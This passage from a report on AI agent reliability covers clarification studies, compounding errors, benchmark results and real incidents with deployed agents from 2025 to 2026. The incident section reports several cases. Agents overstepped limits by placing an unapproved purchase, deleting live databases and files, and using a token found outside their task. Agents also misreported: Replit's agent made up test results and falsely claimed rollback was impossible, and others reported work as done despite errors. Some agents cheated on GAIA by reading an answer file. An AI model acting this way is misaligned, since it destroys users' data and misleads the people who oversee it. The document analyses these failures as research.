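A simpler approach requires no training. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) has the agent report two numbers before each action: its confidence that the action will help, and how incomplete the request seems, from 0 (fully specified) to 1 (missing critical details). The agent has to ask if the second number is 0.5 or more. With only one number, low confidence could mean that the task is hard or that the request is vague, and only a vague request calls for a question. *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents* (Suri, Mathur and colleagues)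 makes a similar distinction for each value that a tool needs, much like the slots in the old Siri and Alexa.

Matsnev's agents got better at telling vague requests from complete ones, but they did not succeed at more tasks. The average success rate across five models and five benchmarks was 28.6% with a single confidence figure and 27.0% with the two separate numbers. A difference that small could be chance, although Matsnev saw agents spend much of their reasoning on whether the request was complete and little on the task.

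The cut-off also matters a great deal. On simulated household tasks, GPT-5.1 caught 48% of the vague requests with a cut-off of 0.5 but only 4% with 0.75. A developer would have to choose the cut-off separately for each model and kind of task.

### The cost of interrupting

Pu and colleagues tested whether agents ask less when the user's time is scarce. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the shortened MCP-Atlas tasks and changed only a note about the user. Without questions, the agent met an average of 39.3% of each task's requirements.

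| Note about the user | Questions in 300 trials | Points gained |
|---|---|---|
| Very busy, so interrupt only to prevent a factual failure | 124 | 16.7 |
| No note | 186 | 23.3 |
| Working on other things but available | 241 | 23.8 |
| Waiting to answer questions, so do not guess | 266 | 25.6 |

Gains shrank as the number of questions grew. Going from the busy-user note to no note brought 62 more questions and added 6.6 points, while going from no note to the waiting-user note brought another 80 questions but added only 2.3 points. Sonnet 4.5 also somewhat favored the tasks where questions were most needed. It asked about once per trial when the missing detail was critical and the user was waiting, but only about once in five trials when it could infer the detail and the user was busy.

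An accurate note about the user's availability is therefore an easy way to adjust how often an agent asks. But the simulated user was never busy, so the experiment measured how the agent limited its questions, not how much time or concentration a person would lose by answering them. Without that measurement, we can't tell which row of the table is best for the user.

Too many questions can also lower an agent's success rate. Deng and colleagues varied the maximum number of questions and found that average success rose from about 15% to over 21% at moderate limits, then levelled off or fell. They suggest that unnecessary exchanges fill the agent's context with distracting text. But a few good questions can reduce the number of steps a task takes. One of their agents averaged 24 steps per task without questions and 19.5 with them, counting the questions.

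### Simulated and real users

Language models played the user in the experiments by Pu, Tao and Deng and their colleagues, and in *Ambig-SWE*. These simulated users reply at once and are given the missing details. In Matsnev's test, any request for clarification on a vague task revealed the complete original instruction, however poor the question. Real users may take an hour to reply, misread the question or give an answer they later regret.

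The *Ambig-SWE* team warns that its simulated user may be more cooperative than real ones, and Tao and colleagues say that theirs may not capture how varied and unpredictable real replies are. Some tests make the simulated user less helpful. In *Ambig-SWE*, for example, it replied that it did not have the information whenever the original report lacked the answer. But a real person may know more or less than their report contains.

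The measured gains are therefore probably higher than those an agent would achieve with real users. If people could supply only half of the missing details, and the agent did no worse after an unanswered question than if it hadn't asked, the gain would roughly halve. Wrong answers would reduce it further, because the agent would act on them with more confidence than it had in its own guess.

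## How errors add up over long tasks, repeated runs and large sets of tools

Even when an agent knows exactly what the user wants, the task may take hundreds of tool calls. The simplest model assumes that each step succeeds with probability *p* and that nobody corrects a mistake, so a task of *n* steps succeeds with probability *pⁿ*.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 70 steps | 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
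| 95% | 60% | 3% | Almost 0% |
| 99% | 90% | 49% | 5% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 93% | 74% |

If errors are independent and any one of them fails the task, an agent that gets 99% of steps right would complete only about half of its 70-step tasks. To complete 90% of them, it would have to get 99.85% of steps right.

### Tests where mistakes last

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine small or older models on artificial tasks that come close to these assumptions. In one task, the agent follows a chain of points and has to inspect each one to learn where the next is, so it cannot plan the route in advance. The table shows how often four of the models reached the end.

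| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 93% | 67% | 0% |

Under the simple model, doubling the number of steps squares the success rate. Qwen2.5-72B completed 87% of the eight-step chains, so it should have completed about 76% of the 16-step ones, but it completed only 13%. The rates all look like multiples of one-fifteenth, which suggests about 15 attempts at each length. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, even with so few attempts.

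Across all four kinds of task, *pⁿ* fit the decline in success better than two other curves in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, success stayed high up to a certain task length and then dropped sharply.

In the longer runs, average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last. This doesn't prove that the models got worse at individual steps, because one of the tasks was to track several account balances, where an early mistake can make every later balance wrong.

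Mittal also found that success fell faster as tasks got longer when the model saw only a shortened history of its work. Codex and Claude Code shorten long histories too, so they may have the same problem, although their summaries may keep more of what matters.

### What the simple model leaves out

Agents can repair their mistakes. If an agent makes a mistake on 1% of steps but notices and fixes nine out of ten, only 0.1% of steps leave a lasting error. A 70-step task then succeeds 93% of the time, compared with 49% if the agent fixes none of its mistakes.

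Errors are easiest to repair when they are visible. Rabanser and colleagues introduced faults, such as failed logins and broken tool calls, with a probability of 20%. Most models completed nearly as many tasks as they did without the faults, presumably because a failed login returns an error message that the agent can read.

Misreading a number doesn't trigger an error message. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) reports on agents that edited documents using only screenshots, clicks and keystrokes. Five of the models lost no points to errors in clicking, typing or saving. For each of the seven models it audited, misreading the screen caused between 48% and 100% of the lost points. In 349 of the 400 finished attempts that lost points, the agent reported the work as done without mentioning any limitation.

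Steps also differ in difficulty. If 69 steps each succeed 99.99% of the time and one step succeeds 50% of the time, the whole task succeeds 49.7% of the time. A task with 70 steps at 99% each has almost the same success rate, but in the first task a developer would gain almost nothing by improving the 69 easy steps. With a vague request, the hard step may be working out which object the user means.

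Finally, mistakes may not be independent. Suppose each of 70 steps still succeeds 99% of the time, but the mistakes all occur in the same run, so the agent gets every step right in 99 runs out of 100 and every step wrong in the other. The task then succeeds 99% of the time. For a given average error rate, clustering the mistakes makes more runs flawless and the remaining runs much worse.

### Repeated attempts at the same task

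When an agent attempts a task *k* times, pass@k is the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. The table shows three agents that each succeed on 50% of single attempts.

| Agent | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| Always succeeds on half the tasks and always fails on the rest | 50% | 50% |
| Succeeds 90% of the time on half the tasks and 10% on the rest | 78% | 22% |
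| Succeeds half the time on every task, independently | 99.6% | 0.4% |

Pass@k is the useful measure when someone can check the results and keep a good one, as with a software fix that must pass tests. Pass^k is better for work that takes effect each time, such as a weekly clean-up of branches, because a correct second run does not restore the branches that the first one wrongly deleted.

Agents' failures usually fall somewhere between the first and last rows. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) cites an early result in which GPT-4o succeeded on 61% of single attempts at simulated retail customer service tasks but had a pass^8 of only 25%. If every task had the same 61% chance of success and the attempts were independent, pass^8 would have been 0.61⁸, or about 2%. The agent must therefore have been much better at some tasks than others.

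More recent models show the same pattern. *DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) gave 24 models three attempts at each of 750 tasks that used tools from 121 online services. The best model succeeded on all three attempts at 51% of the tasks, and the strongest models' single-attempt scores were only seven or eight percentage points higher than their scores for succeeding all three times. If attempts were independent and tasks equally hard, a model with a single-attempt score of 58% would succeed all three times on about 20% of tasks.

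Retrying does not help with a failure that happens every time. For four of the models Artificial Analysis tested, between 29% and 54% of the lost points were on items the model got wrong in every attempt.

### The Princeton reliability tests

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University used two benchmarks to measure reliability separately from the average success rate. The first, GAIA, consists of questions that an assistant answers by browsing the web, reading files and combining what it finds. Each question has a definite answer, but the assistant can choose how to reach it. The 165 questions they used range from simple lookups to problems that need several tools.

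In the second benchmark, tau-bench, the agent handles customer service for an airline. It talks to a simulated customer, looks up and changes records in a database, and has to follow the company's rules on bookings, refunds and cancellations. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the remaining 26.

They divided the four parts of reliability described earlier into twelve measures.

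| Group | What the measures cover |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same mix of actions, take those actions in the same order, and need similar amounts of time and money |
| Robustness | How much of its success rate the agent keeps when tools fail, when data formats change, and when someone rewords the request |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate, whether it is higher for successes than for failures, and a combined score for both |
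| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are |

Each agent attempted every task five times. Where possible, the researchers switched off the deliberate randomness in how a model chooses its words. The results still varied, because servers do not always do the calculations in the same order, and tiny numerical differences can change a model's choice. The agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order.

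Reliability improved moderately on tau-bench but barely on GAIA, possibly because tau-bench's fixed rules and small set of actions make it easier to behave the same way each time, while GAIA's open-ended searches can go wrong in more ways. The two benchmarks also differ in difficulty and in how the researchers ran them, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of structure.

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* covers the final version of the study, which added GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. All four were noticeably more accurate than earlier models, but on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Across the tracker's 15 agents, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, but the overall reliability score only from 0.69 to 0.87.

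The final version also corrects the measure of consistent outcomes. The original formula gave a task a score of zero unless all five runs ended the same way. The corrected formula, (2*p* − 1)² as described earlier, gives a score of 0.36 for four successes in five runs and 0.04 for three.

The tracker's scores on this measure range from 0.55 to 0.87. A score of 0.87 means that between 14% and 20% of tasks had mixed outcomes, depending on how evenly the successes and failures were split, while a score of 0.55 means that between 47% and 70% did. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model can approach a task in more ways.

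The researchers also found that agents could cheat on GAIA. The agents could open a file containing the correct answers, and in many cases an agent went straight to a website that hosted a copy of them. Other faults made the test too hard. For example, missing software caused agents to fail every task that involved an Excel file. The team fixed these problems, so GAIA scores from before and after the changes are not directly comparable.

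Surprisingly, most agents in the robustness tests coped well with failing tools, but rewording a request without changing its meaning cut their success rate to between 76% and 96% of its original level. An agent may therefore carry out "cancel my subscription" but fail when the user says "end my plan".

Agents' average stated confidence has become more realistic, but many agents still cannot tell which of their answers are wrong. The tracker estimates how likely an agent is to report higher confidence for a task it got right than for one it got wrong. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and the most accurate agent scores 0.54. Horvitz's rule for when to act depends on this ability because it uses a separate probability for each decision.

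None of the twelve measures covers whether an agent can recover from a failure. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) recommends also measuring recoverability in systems that change their surroundings or keep a memory.

### How success falls with task length

Khanal and colleagues tested the effect of task length on ten open-weight models, using 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. They sorted the tasks by how long each would take a person. Each model was meant to attempt every task three times in each of two harnesses, but not all attempts were completed, leaving 23,392 runs. The table gives success rates in the simpler harness.

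| Model | Up to 5 minutes | 5–30 minutes | 30–120 minutes | Over 120 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9% | 93.9% | 81.8% | 82.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 92.9% | 92.9% | 84.8% | 79.8% |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 94.9% | 89.9% | 78.8% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3 30B | 75.8% | 47.5% | 22.2% | 34.3% |
| Average of all ten | 76.3% | 59.8% | 50.5% | 52.1% |

Success on short tasks was a poor predictor of success on long ones. GLM-4.5 Air scored highest on short tasks (first column) but came fourth on long ones (last column).

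The kind of work mattered as much as its length. On a scale from 0 to 1 with partial credit, the average score for software tasks fell from 0.90 on the shortest to 0.44 on the longest, while the score for document processing fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. One reason is that human time is a poor measure of an agent's work. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, while a software task of the same length needs 15 to 25.

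The paper's own figures do not support its conclusion that success falls faster than it would if every step failed independently. The paper assumes that tasks of 30 to 120 minutes have about four times as many steps as the shortest tasks. If steps failed independently, a model's success rate on these longer tasks would be its rate on the shortest tasks raised to the fourth power. For Qwen3 30B, the predicted rate is 33% and the actual rate was 22%, which fits the paper's claim. GLM-4.5 Air also did slightly worse than predicted, but the other eight models did better. Mistral's 24B model, for example, was predicted to complete 30% of the longer tasks and completed 63%.

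Khanal and colleagues explain the supposed extra failures by saying that one mistake tends to lead to another. But clustering alone would raise the success rate, as it did in the 70-step example above, to 99%. Mistakes would also have to become more frequent as the task goes on to lower the success rate further.

Some of the longer tasks were probably harder from the start. The share of runs that ended before the first part was finished rose from 1% on the shortest tasks to 25% on the longest for GLM-4.5 Air, and from 2% to 11% for DeepSeek V3. Few errors can have accumulated by that point. The harness also stopped runs that used too many steps or too much text, which would have affected long tasks most.

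The second harness let agents write notes to themselves and showed them the notes at every step. This did not improve any model's partial-credit score on the two longer groups of tasks, and it made six of the ten worse. The suggested explanation is that writing and rereading notes used up steps and space in the prompt. Better-designed notes might still help.

The number of tool calls that depend on one another seems to predict difficulty better than the time a person would need. In the tests by Kamiński and colleagues, the average pass^3 was 39% for tasks that needed a chain of one or two tools, 23% for three or four, and 13% for five or more. These scores are probably too low in absolute terms, because the scoring program replayed recorded results and rejected some valid routes missing from the recording. Human reviewers agreed with 74% of the program's verdicts on one model, and with about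 95% of its passing verdicts.

### Choosing from a long list of tools

Before each tool call, the agent also has to pick the right tool. Developers often connect an agent to many services, and each service adds tools to the list it must choose from. *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026) varied the length of this list. The model chose the right tool 92.4% of the time with 15 tools and 78.2% of the time with 640.

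This difference grows over a task. If a task needs five correct choices in a row and the agent never recovers from a wrong one, it has a 67% chance of making all five at the first rate and a 29% chance at the second.

Kamiński and colleagues measured the effect on whole tasks. In their main test, each agent saw the tools it needed and a fixed number of others. When the agents were given the full catalog of 1,168 tools instead, the success rate fell by 16 to 23 percentage points. This drop reflects the difficulty of both finding the right tools and using them.

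Even a short list can contain too many tools. In *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?*, Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026) trained a small program to decide how many tools to show a model for each request. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose correctly 93.1% of the time with these lists, which usually had fewer than five tools, and 87.1% when it always saw five. The gap was wider (76.8% compared with 60.9%) when the right tool was on the list but not at the top.

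A shorter list may also leave out the right tool. In tests on one collection of 3,251 tools, a fixed list of five included the right tool for 64.7% of requests, compared with 61.9% for the trained program, which showed slightly fewer tools on average.

Long lists cause trouble partly because the model has to read a description of every tool. Using Repantis and colleagues' estimate of about 200 tokens per description, 640 tools take up 128,000 tokens before the model reads the request. *Network and Systems Performance Characterization of MCP-Enabled LLM Agents* (2025) found that prompts grow roughly in proportion to the number of tools, and reported that the coding assistants Cursor and Cline allow at most 40 tools at a time. An agent may also use tools less when the list is long. In *OSWorld-MCP* (2025), describing all 158 tools to Gemini 2.5 Pro made it markedly less likely to use any of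 them.

Researchers disagree about how much similar tools add to the problem. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) identifies similarity between options as the main reason accuracy falls. *MCP-Flow* (2025) reports that leading agents have trouble choosing between tools that do much the same thing. But in the main test by Kamiński and colleagues, half of the extra tools had the same name as a needed tool on a different service, and agents called a tool with the right name on the wrong service in only 0.2% of runs. Their tasks built around confusing tool names were among the easiest. Tools with the same name may still have clearly different descriptions, which would help explain the conflicting results.

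An agent with few tools can still have many possible actions. A shell is a single tool with only one description for the model to read, but it allows more actions than any catalog of tools. This may be one reason agents with only a shell did better than agents with 60 separate tools in the tests by Mak and colleagues. A shell makes it easier to choose a tool, but it doesn't prevent the model from choosing a bad command.

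### Computer-use scores in late 2026

The strongest agents now do well on tests of ordinary computer work. OSWorld, the best-known of these tests, gives agents tasks in desktop programs and websites. The scores below are not directly comparable because the tests differ in difficulty and scoring.

| Test | Leading scores | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified | Intelligence-Indeed Agent 90.2%, Claude Fable 5 86.0% | Tasks completed |
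| OSWorld 2.0, up to 500 steps | Claude Fable 5.1 77.9%, GPT-6 Astra 72.6%, Claude Opus 5 70.6% | Credit for partly completed tasks |
| Office tasks in a browser | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5, all 98% | Credit for each correct item in the finished files |

The first row comes from Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), as of August, and the second from its *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard*. Yutori sells a competing model but takes the OSWorld-Verified figures from the benchmark's own team. Artificial Analysis published the office results in December. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describe newer models released in November.

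OpenAI estimates that each OSWorld 2.0 task takes Astra about 40 minutes and GPT-5.6 Sol about 75. Astra scored 72.6%, but the test gives partial credit, so this is not the share of tasks it finished. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) divides more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 smaller goals. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% by this method, compared with 83.4% on the original OSWorld.

The office results are the best evidence here that models can succeed at long tasks. Most of the 52 tasks allowed 120 turns, and Opus 5.5 scored 100% on all but two, both of which required the agent to follow a drawn line. If the tasks took close to the allowed number of turns, a model that made even one uncorrected mistake in every hundred actions could not have scored this well. On familiar work, then, the best models either make very few mistakes or correct nearly all of them.

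But most computer-use benchmarks state the task fully. In an example from Artificial Analysis, the agent has to fill in the June total in cell C5 and save the file. Unlike in tests that vary the instruction, it doesn't have to guess what the user wants. If the user asked it to "fix the totals" in the same spreadsheet, it would have to decide which totals are wrong and whether to change the formulas or the numbers they add up.

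## Accidents with deployed agents, 2025 to 2026

Agents in everyday use have bought groceries without approval and deleted databases, project files and unfinished code. Vague instructions explain only some of these accidents. In others, the agent broke an explicit instruction or had access to far more than its task required.

### Operator and the dozen eggs

In early 2025, the columnist Geoffrey Fowler tried Operator, an OpenAI agent that used websites on a person's behalf. He wrote in The Washington Post that he gave it an address and asked it to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered." His request did not specify whether Operator could buy the eggs.

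To search grocery delivery services, Operator needed Fowler's logins, which also let it use the credit cards saved there. It found eggs for $5.99 on Mercato, but the site had a $20 minimum order. Fowler told Operator it could add more eggs to check the final price. Instead, it switched to Instacart and placed an order. The total was $31.43, according to the entry *OpenAI's Operator Agent Reportedly Executed Unauthorized $31.43 Transaction Despite Safety Protocol* in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures.

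OpenAI had said that Operator would ask the user to confirm a purchase. That step would have stopped the order if it had worked, as would an account with no saved card. Instead, the order went through and Fowler received the eggs. In a statement reprinted by the NZ Herald, OpenAI accepted that Operator had made a mistake. It said it was investigating why the agent "occasionally doesn't send confirmations", so this was probably not the only time it failed to ask. This is the best-supported case here because the user and the company agree on the main facts.

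### Replit's agent and the code freeze

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app on Replit, a platform where an AI agent writes the software. He had spent nine days with the agent on an interface for a database of business contacts.

The instructions to Replit's agent were fairly explicit. Lemkin, the user, had told it not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). The project was also under what Fortune (2025) quotes as a "code and action freeze", so the ban covered commands as well as code edits. But the agent still had access to the live database, and it deleted the records of more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

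The agent then made the accident worse by misreporting it. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page lists made-up test results, fake data and a false claim that nobody could undo the deletion. Lemkin seems to have believed this claim, although The Stack notes that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback feature that also reversed database changes. Replit recovered the data, according to an article reposted as *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*.

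The freeze was an instruction in a conversation, so it worked only as long as the model obeyed it, and a clearer request would not have helped. A lock on the database, or a separate copy for development, would have protected the live data even if the model disobeyed. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company had started to separate development databases from live ones.

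### The PocketOS database

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and customer records. It lost its live database on 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page. The company's founder, Jer Crane, was using the coding tool Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6.

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, Crane reports that the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. It found a mismatched credential and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. The volume held the live data, and deleting it took nine seconds.

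Crane does not give the wording of the task, so outsiders cannot judge how vague it was. The agent did have standing rules, including one it later quoted that banned destructive Git commands unless the user asked for them. The wording of that rule did not cover the deletion, although its purpose did, because the agent deleted the volume through Railway's API, the interface programs use to send commands to the company.

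The agent made the deletion using a token, a kind of password for programs, that it had found in a file unrelated to its task. Railway replied in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The two accounts differ on several points.

| | Crane (PocketOS) | Abdelwahab (Railway) |
|---|---|---|
| The token | Made for adding and removing web domains, with no warning that it could delete data | Set up with access to the whole account |
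| Narrower tokens | Railway had none | Railway had them, but did not make the choice obvious |
| Backups | Stored on the same volume, so the deletion took them too | Copies also existed at another site, but the deletion made backups look unavailable |
| Recovery | After 30 hours, only a backup three months old | Later, all the data |

Crane describes the token's purpose and Abdelwahab its scope, so their descriptions are compatible. They disagree about narrower tokens, and each may be partly right. The tokens Abdelwahab lists limit a program to one workspace, project or environment. Only a separate login system, meant for other companies' apps, also limits which actions the program may take there. An ordinary token for managing domains could therefore still have deleted a volume, but a token limited to the staging environment might have kept the agent away from the live data.

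A delay would also have prevented the loss. Railway already kept volumes deleted through its website for 48 hours, but deletions through its API took effect immediately. In the support forum thread *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee explains this difference to another customer, who had lost a volume on 13 April. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to its API. Crane wants an additional confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as a text message to the owner.

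The morning after the deletion, people arrived to collect cars and the rental companies had no record of them. Crane restored the old backup and helped the companies reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway then recovered the database. According to Tom's Hardware, Crane's company and Railway later worked together to improve Railway's tools.

### 48,218 project files

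In September 2026 a developer reported that Claude Code had deleted most of a working project on a Windows computer. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the developer was repairing software for analysing stock options and wanted Claude Code to copy the relevant files, fix and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. Ten of the eleven jobs went well. The last was to rebuild the test copy, called the mirror.

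This request identified both what to change and what to protect. The agent's mistake was technical, as Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, explains:

1. An existing script could not update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old one.
2. The mirror contained 614 junctions, which are Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead to another place on the disk.
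3. The script went through the junctions into the live project and deleted the files there.
4. After 103 seconds it had deleted 55,550 files, of which only 7,332 belonged to the mirror.

Claude Code had permission to change the originals, though the task only required reading them. Its sandbox limits which files a command can reach, but Antipov notes that on Windows it works only inside WSL2, a Linux system that runs within Windows. A trial run that counted files without deleting them might have exposed the error, since the total would have been more than seven times the size of the mirror. A list of file names would have been less useful, because a file reached through a junction appears to be inside the mirror.

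The agent reported the damage at once, telling the developer to stop and read because it had broken something. But it had also damaged the project's Git history. Git could still list thousands of file names but no longer had their contents, and the developer had no up-to-date copy elsewhere. The reports do not mention a successful recovery.

This account rests entirely on one Reddit post, which has since disappeared. TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* describes the deletion as alleged, and Antipov says nobody has independently confirmed its scale. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* presents the deletion as fact, but its only source is TechRadar, so it adds no further evidence.

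### 29 worktrees

A less famous case shows the problem of a vague target more clearly. A Git worktree is a separate folder for one branch, so a developer can work on several branches at once. Mergify's *The Day My AI Agent Deleted 29 Git Worktrees* describes how Claude offered to clean up "the ones you don't need anymore". The phrase sounded as if Claude knew which ones those were, and the author did not check whether it did.

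Claude then force-deleted worktrees containing changes that the author had not yet committed (saved to Git's history). It reassured the author that branches survive when their worktrees are deleted, which is true but doesn't bring back uncommitted work. The author describes those files as lost for good. Claude needed permission to delete worktrees for this job, so narrower access would not have helped much. It would have helped to show the list first, or to use Git's ordinary removal command, which refuses to delete a worktree with uncommitted changes unless the user forces it.

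The agent wrote the vague words here, and the user accepted them. A confirmation step protects a user only if it identifies what the agent is about to change.

### The Swedish television edit

In October 2026 the newspaper *Aftonbladet* reported that an AI agent had erased the finished edit of a Swedish reality series, *The Challenge Sverige*. Its unnamed sources said the production company, Mastiff, had given the agent access to its server. The season was weeks from its 22 November premiere, which the broadcaster, TV4, postponed to 2027. Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) cites *Aftonbladet*'s figure of hundreds of days of lost work.

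TV4 denies that an agent was responsible. Its programme director, Mia Lindqvist, at first said that the cause was unclear and objected to the idea that an agent had acted independently (Gil, 2026, *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show*). TV4 then investigated and blamed human error (Priestley, 2026, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*; Prada, 2026, *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season*).

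No published account describes what the alleged agent was asked to do, so the accident is impossible to reconstruct. The only failure a named person has given details about is that of the backup. The raw footage survived, but the producers have to edit the series again. TV4 has an interest in protecting its supplier, but a named official and an investigation are still stronger evidence than anonymous sources, so this was probably not an agent accident.

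### Sorting the causes

The table leaves out the television edit because nobody has established that an agent was involved.

| Case | Vague target | Unstated limit | Explicit instruction broken | Access broader than the task | No independent backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | No | Yes: nothing was said about buying | No, but OpenAI's own safeguard failed | Yes: saved cards | Does not apply |
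| Replit | No | No | Yes | Yes: the live database | No: rollback worked |
| PocketOS | Unknown | Partly: the quoted rule covered only Git | In spirit | Yes: the whole hosting account | Partly: only Railway could reach the offsite copies |
| 48,218 files | No | No | Yes, through a faulty script | Yes: the original files | Yes |
| Worktrees | Yes | Yes: nothing was said about uncommitted work | No | No | Yes, for uncommitted work |

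Only the worktree case clearly involves a vague target. In the Operator case, the instruction lacked a limit. Asking before acting would have prevented both accidents. It would probably have helped at PocketOS too, since the agent was about to do something nobody had requested.

Vague instructions did not cause the Replit accident or the deletion of the 48,218 files. In the Replit case, Lemkin had already told the agent to get permission, but it did not do so. The agent that deleted the 48,218 project files had a clear instruction, so it had no reason to ask for clarification. It apparently meant to follow the instruction, but its script did something it had not foreseen.

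The agent had broad access in four of the five cases, but this is partly due to how the cases were selected. Agents with narrow access can delete less, so they rarely make the news. The cases support narrower permissions and separate backups as remedies, but they don't show how many accidents these would prevent.

### What accident reports cannot show

In March 2026 a user reported that Claude Code was erasing uncommitted work every ten minutes. *The Invisible Git Bomb in Your AI Coding Agent* (Bob, 2026) repeated the claim as fact and called the evidence thorough. The evidence included a live demonstration and more than 95 log entries at exact ten-minute intervals. The user later traced the problem to a tool they had built and left running. The log entries were genuine but did not show which program had caused them.

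A list of accidents also omits the runs in which nothing went wrong, so it can't show how often accidents happen. If people run one agent ten million times a month and report 20 accidents, and run another 100,000 times and report two, the second agent has fewer accidents but causes them ten times as often. Claude models appear in three of the five cases in the table, but that may reflect how many programmers use them more than how safe they are. The reports about GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 have the same problem. According to Gil, a Brazilian developer blamed it for deleting a production database, and the investor Matt Shumer said it had deleted almost all the files on a Mac. OpenAI could calculate a rate of serious oversteps from its replay of employees' coding tasks because it also counted the tasks in which nothing went wrong.

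How much publicity an accident gets depends on who had it as well as on the damage. An unwanted $31 order became international news because it happened to a newspaper columnist. Lemkin and Crane run companies and posted their complaints on a social network where reporters look for stories. Other users who lost data may have restored a backup and told nobody, or may not have noticed the loss yet.

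Incident databases collect these stories but still miss accidents that nobody reports. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from the public and groups reports of the same event, with five reports for Replit and three for PocketOS, so that heavy coverage does not inflate the number of incidents. Its entries use words such as "reportedly" and "alleged" because they mostly summarise other people's accounts.

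The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an incident monitor. Its PocketOS entry has a summary labelled as AI-generated and a warning not to report the contents as the OECD's official view. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) says the agent misinterpreted a routine task and deleted all the backups. Crane's account describes a different mistake, in which the agent tried to get past an obstacle. Railway later recovered the data. Neither database gives the number of agent runs, so neither can be used to calculate an accident rate.

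Other fields can set such rates as targets because they count how much people use the equipment. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's goal of at most one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. They open their paper with the Replit and Operator accidents and then measure safety in controlled tests, where they know the number of runs. Their score is

safety = 1 − (share of runs that break a rule) × (average severity of those violations),

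where a language model judges each run, and a violation counts as 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. An agent with four minor violations in 100 runs scores 1 − 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.99. An agent with a single severe one also scores 0.99, though most users would much rather have the first. Accident reports describe such severe failures in detail. One well-documented case is enough to show that a failure is possible and which safeguards did not stop it.

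Agents' apologies are weak evidence of what went wrong. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken and said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the staging environment. A language model writes such an answer from the text in its prompt, which by then included the rules, the command and a question that assumed a mistake. It could have written an equally fluent confession whatever the cause of the deletion. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"* advises caution about the details because some of them came from the chatbot. Replit's agent said it had panicked, but it also falsely said that rollback was impossible. The PocketOS command is better evidence because Crane and Railway published matching versions of it.

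## Approval before an action: by the user and by an automated check

In most of the accidents above, nobody saw the harmful action before it ran. An approval step holds an action until the user, or a second model running as an automated check, has judged it. Users tend to stop reading requests after approving many of them. An automated check doesn't have this problem, but it has to infer what the user meant from the same vague request as the agent.

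### Three ways for a user to supervise an agent

A user can approve each action before it runs, approve a plan before the agent starts, or watch the agent work and interrupt it. The table applies these designs to the instruction "clean up old branches".

| Design | What the user sees | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | The exact delete command, before it runs | A long task brings so many requests that the user stops reading them |
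| Approving a plan | "Find branches on the server with no work in three months, then delete them" | The agent does something that was not in the plan |
| Watching and interrupting | Each command as it runs | The deletion finishes before the user reacts |

A plan would not have included the PocketOS deletion, because the deletion was not part of the task. A person watching would have had at most nine seconds to stop it.

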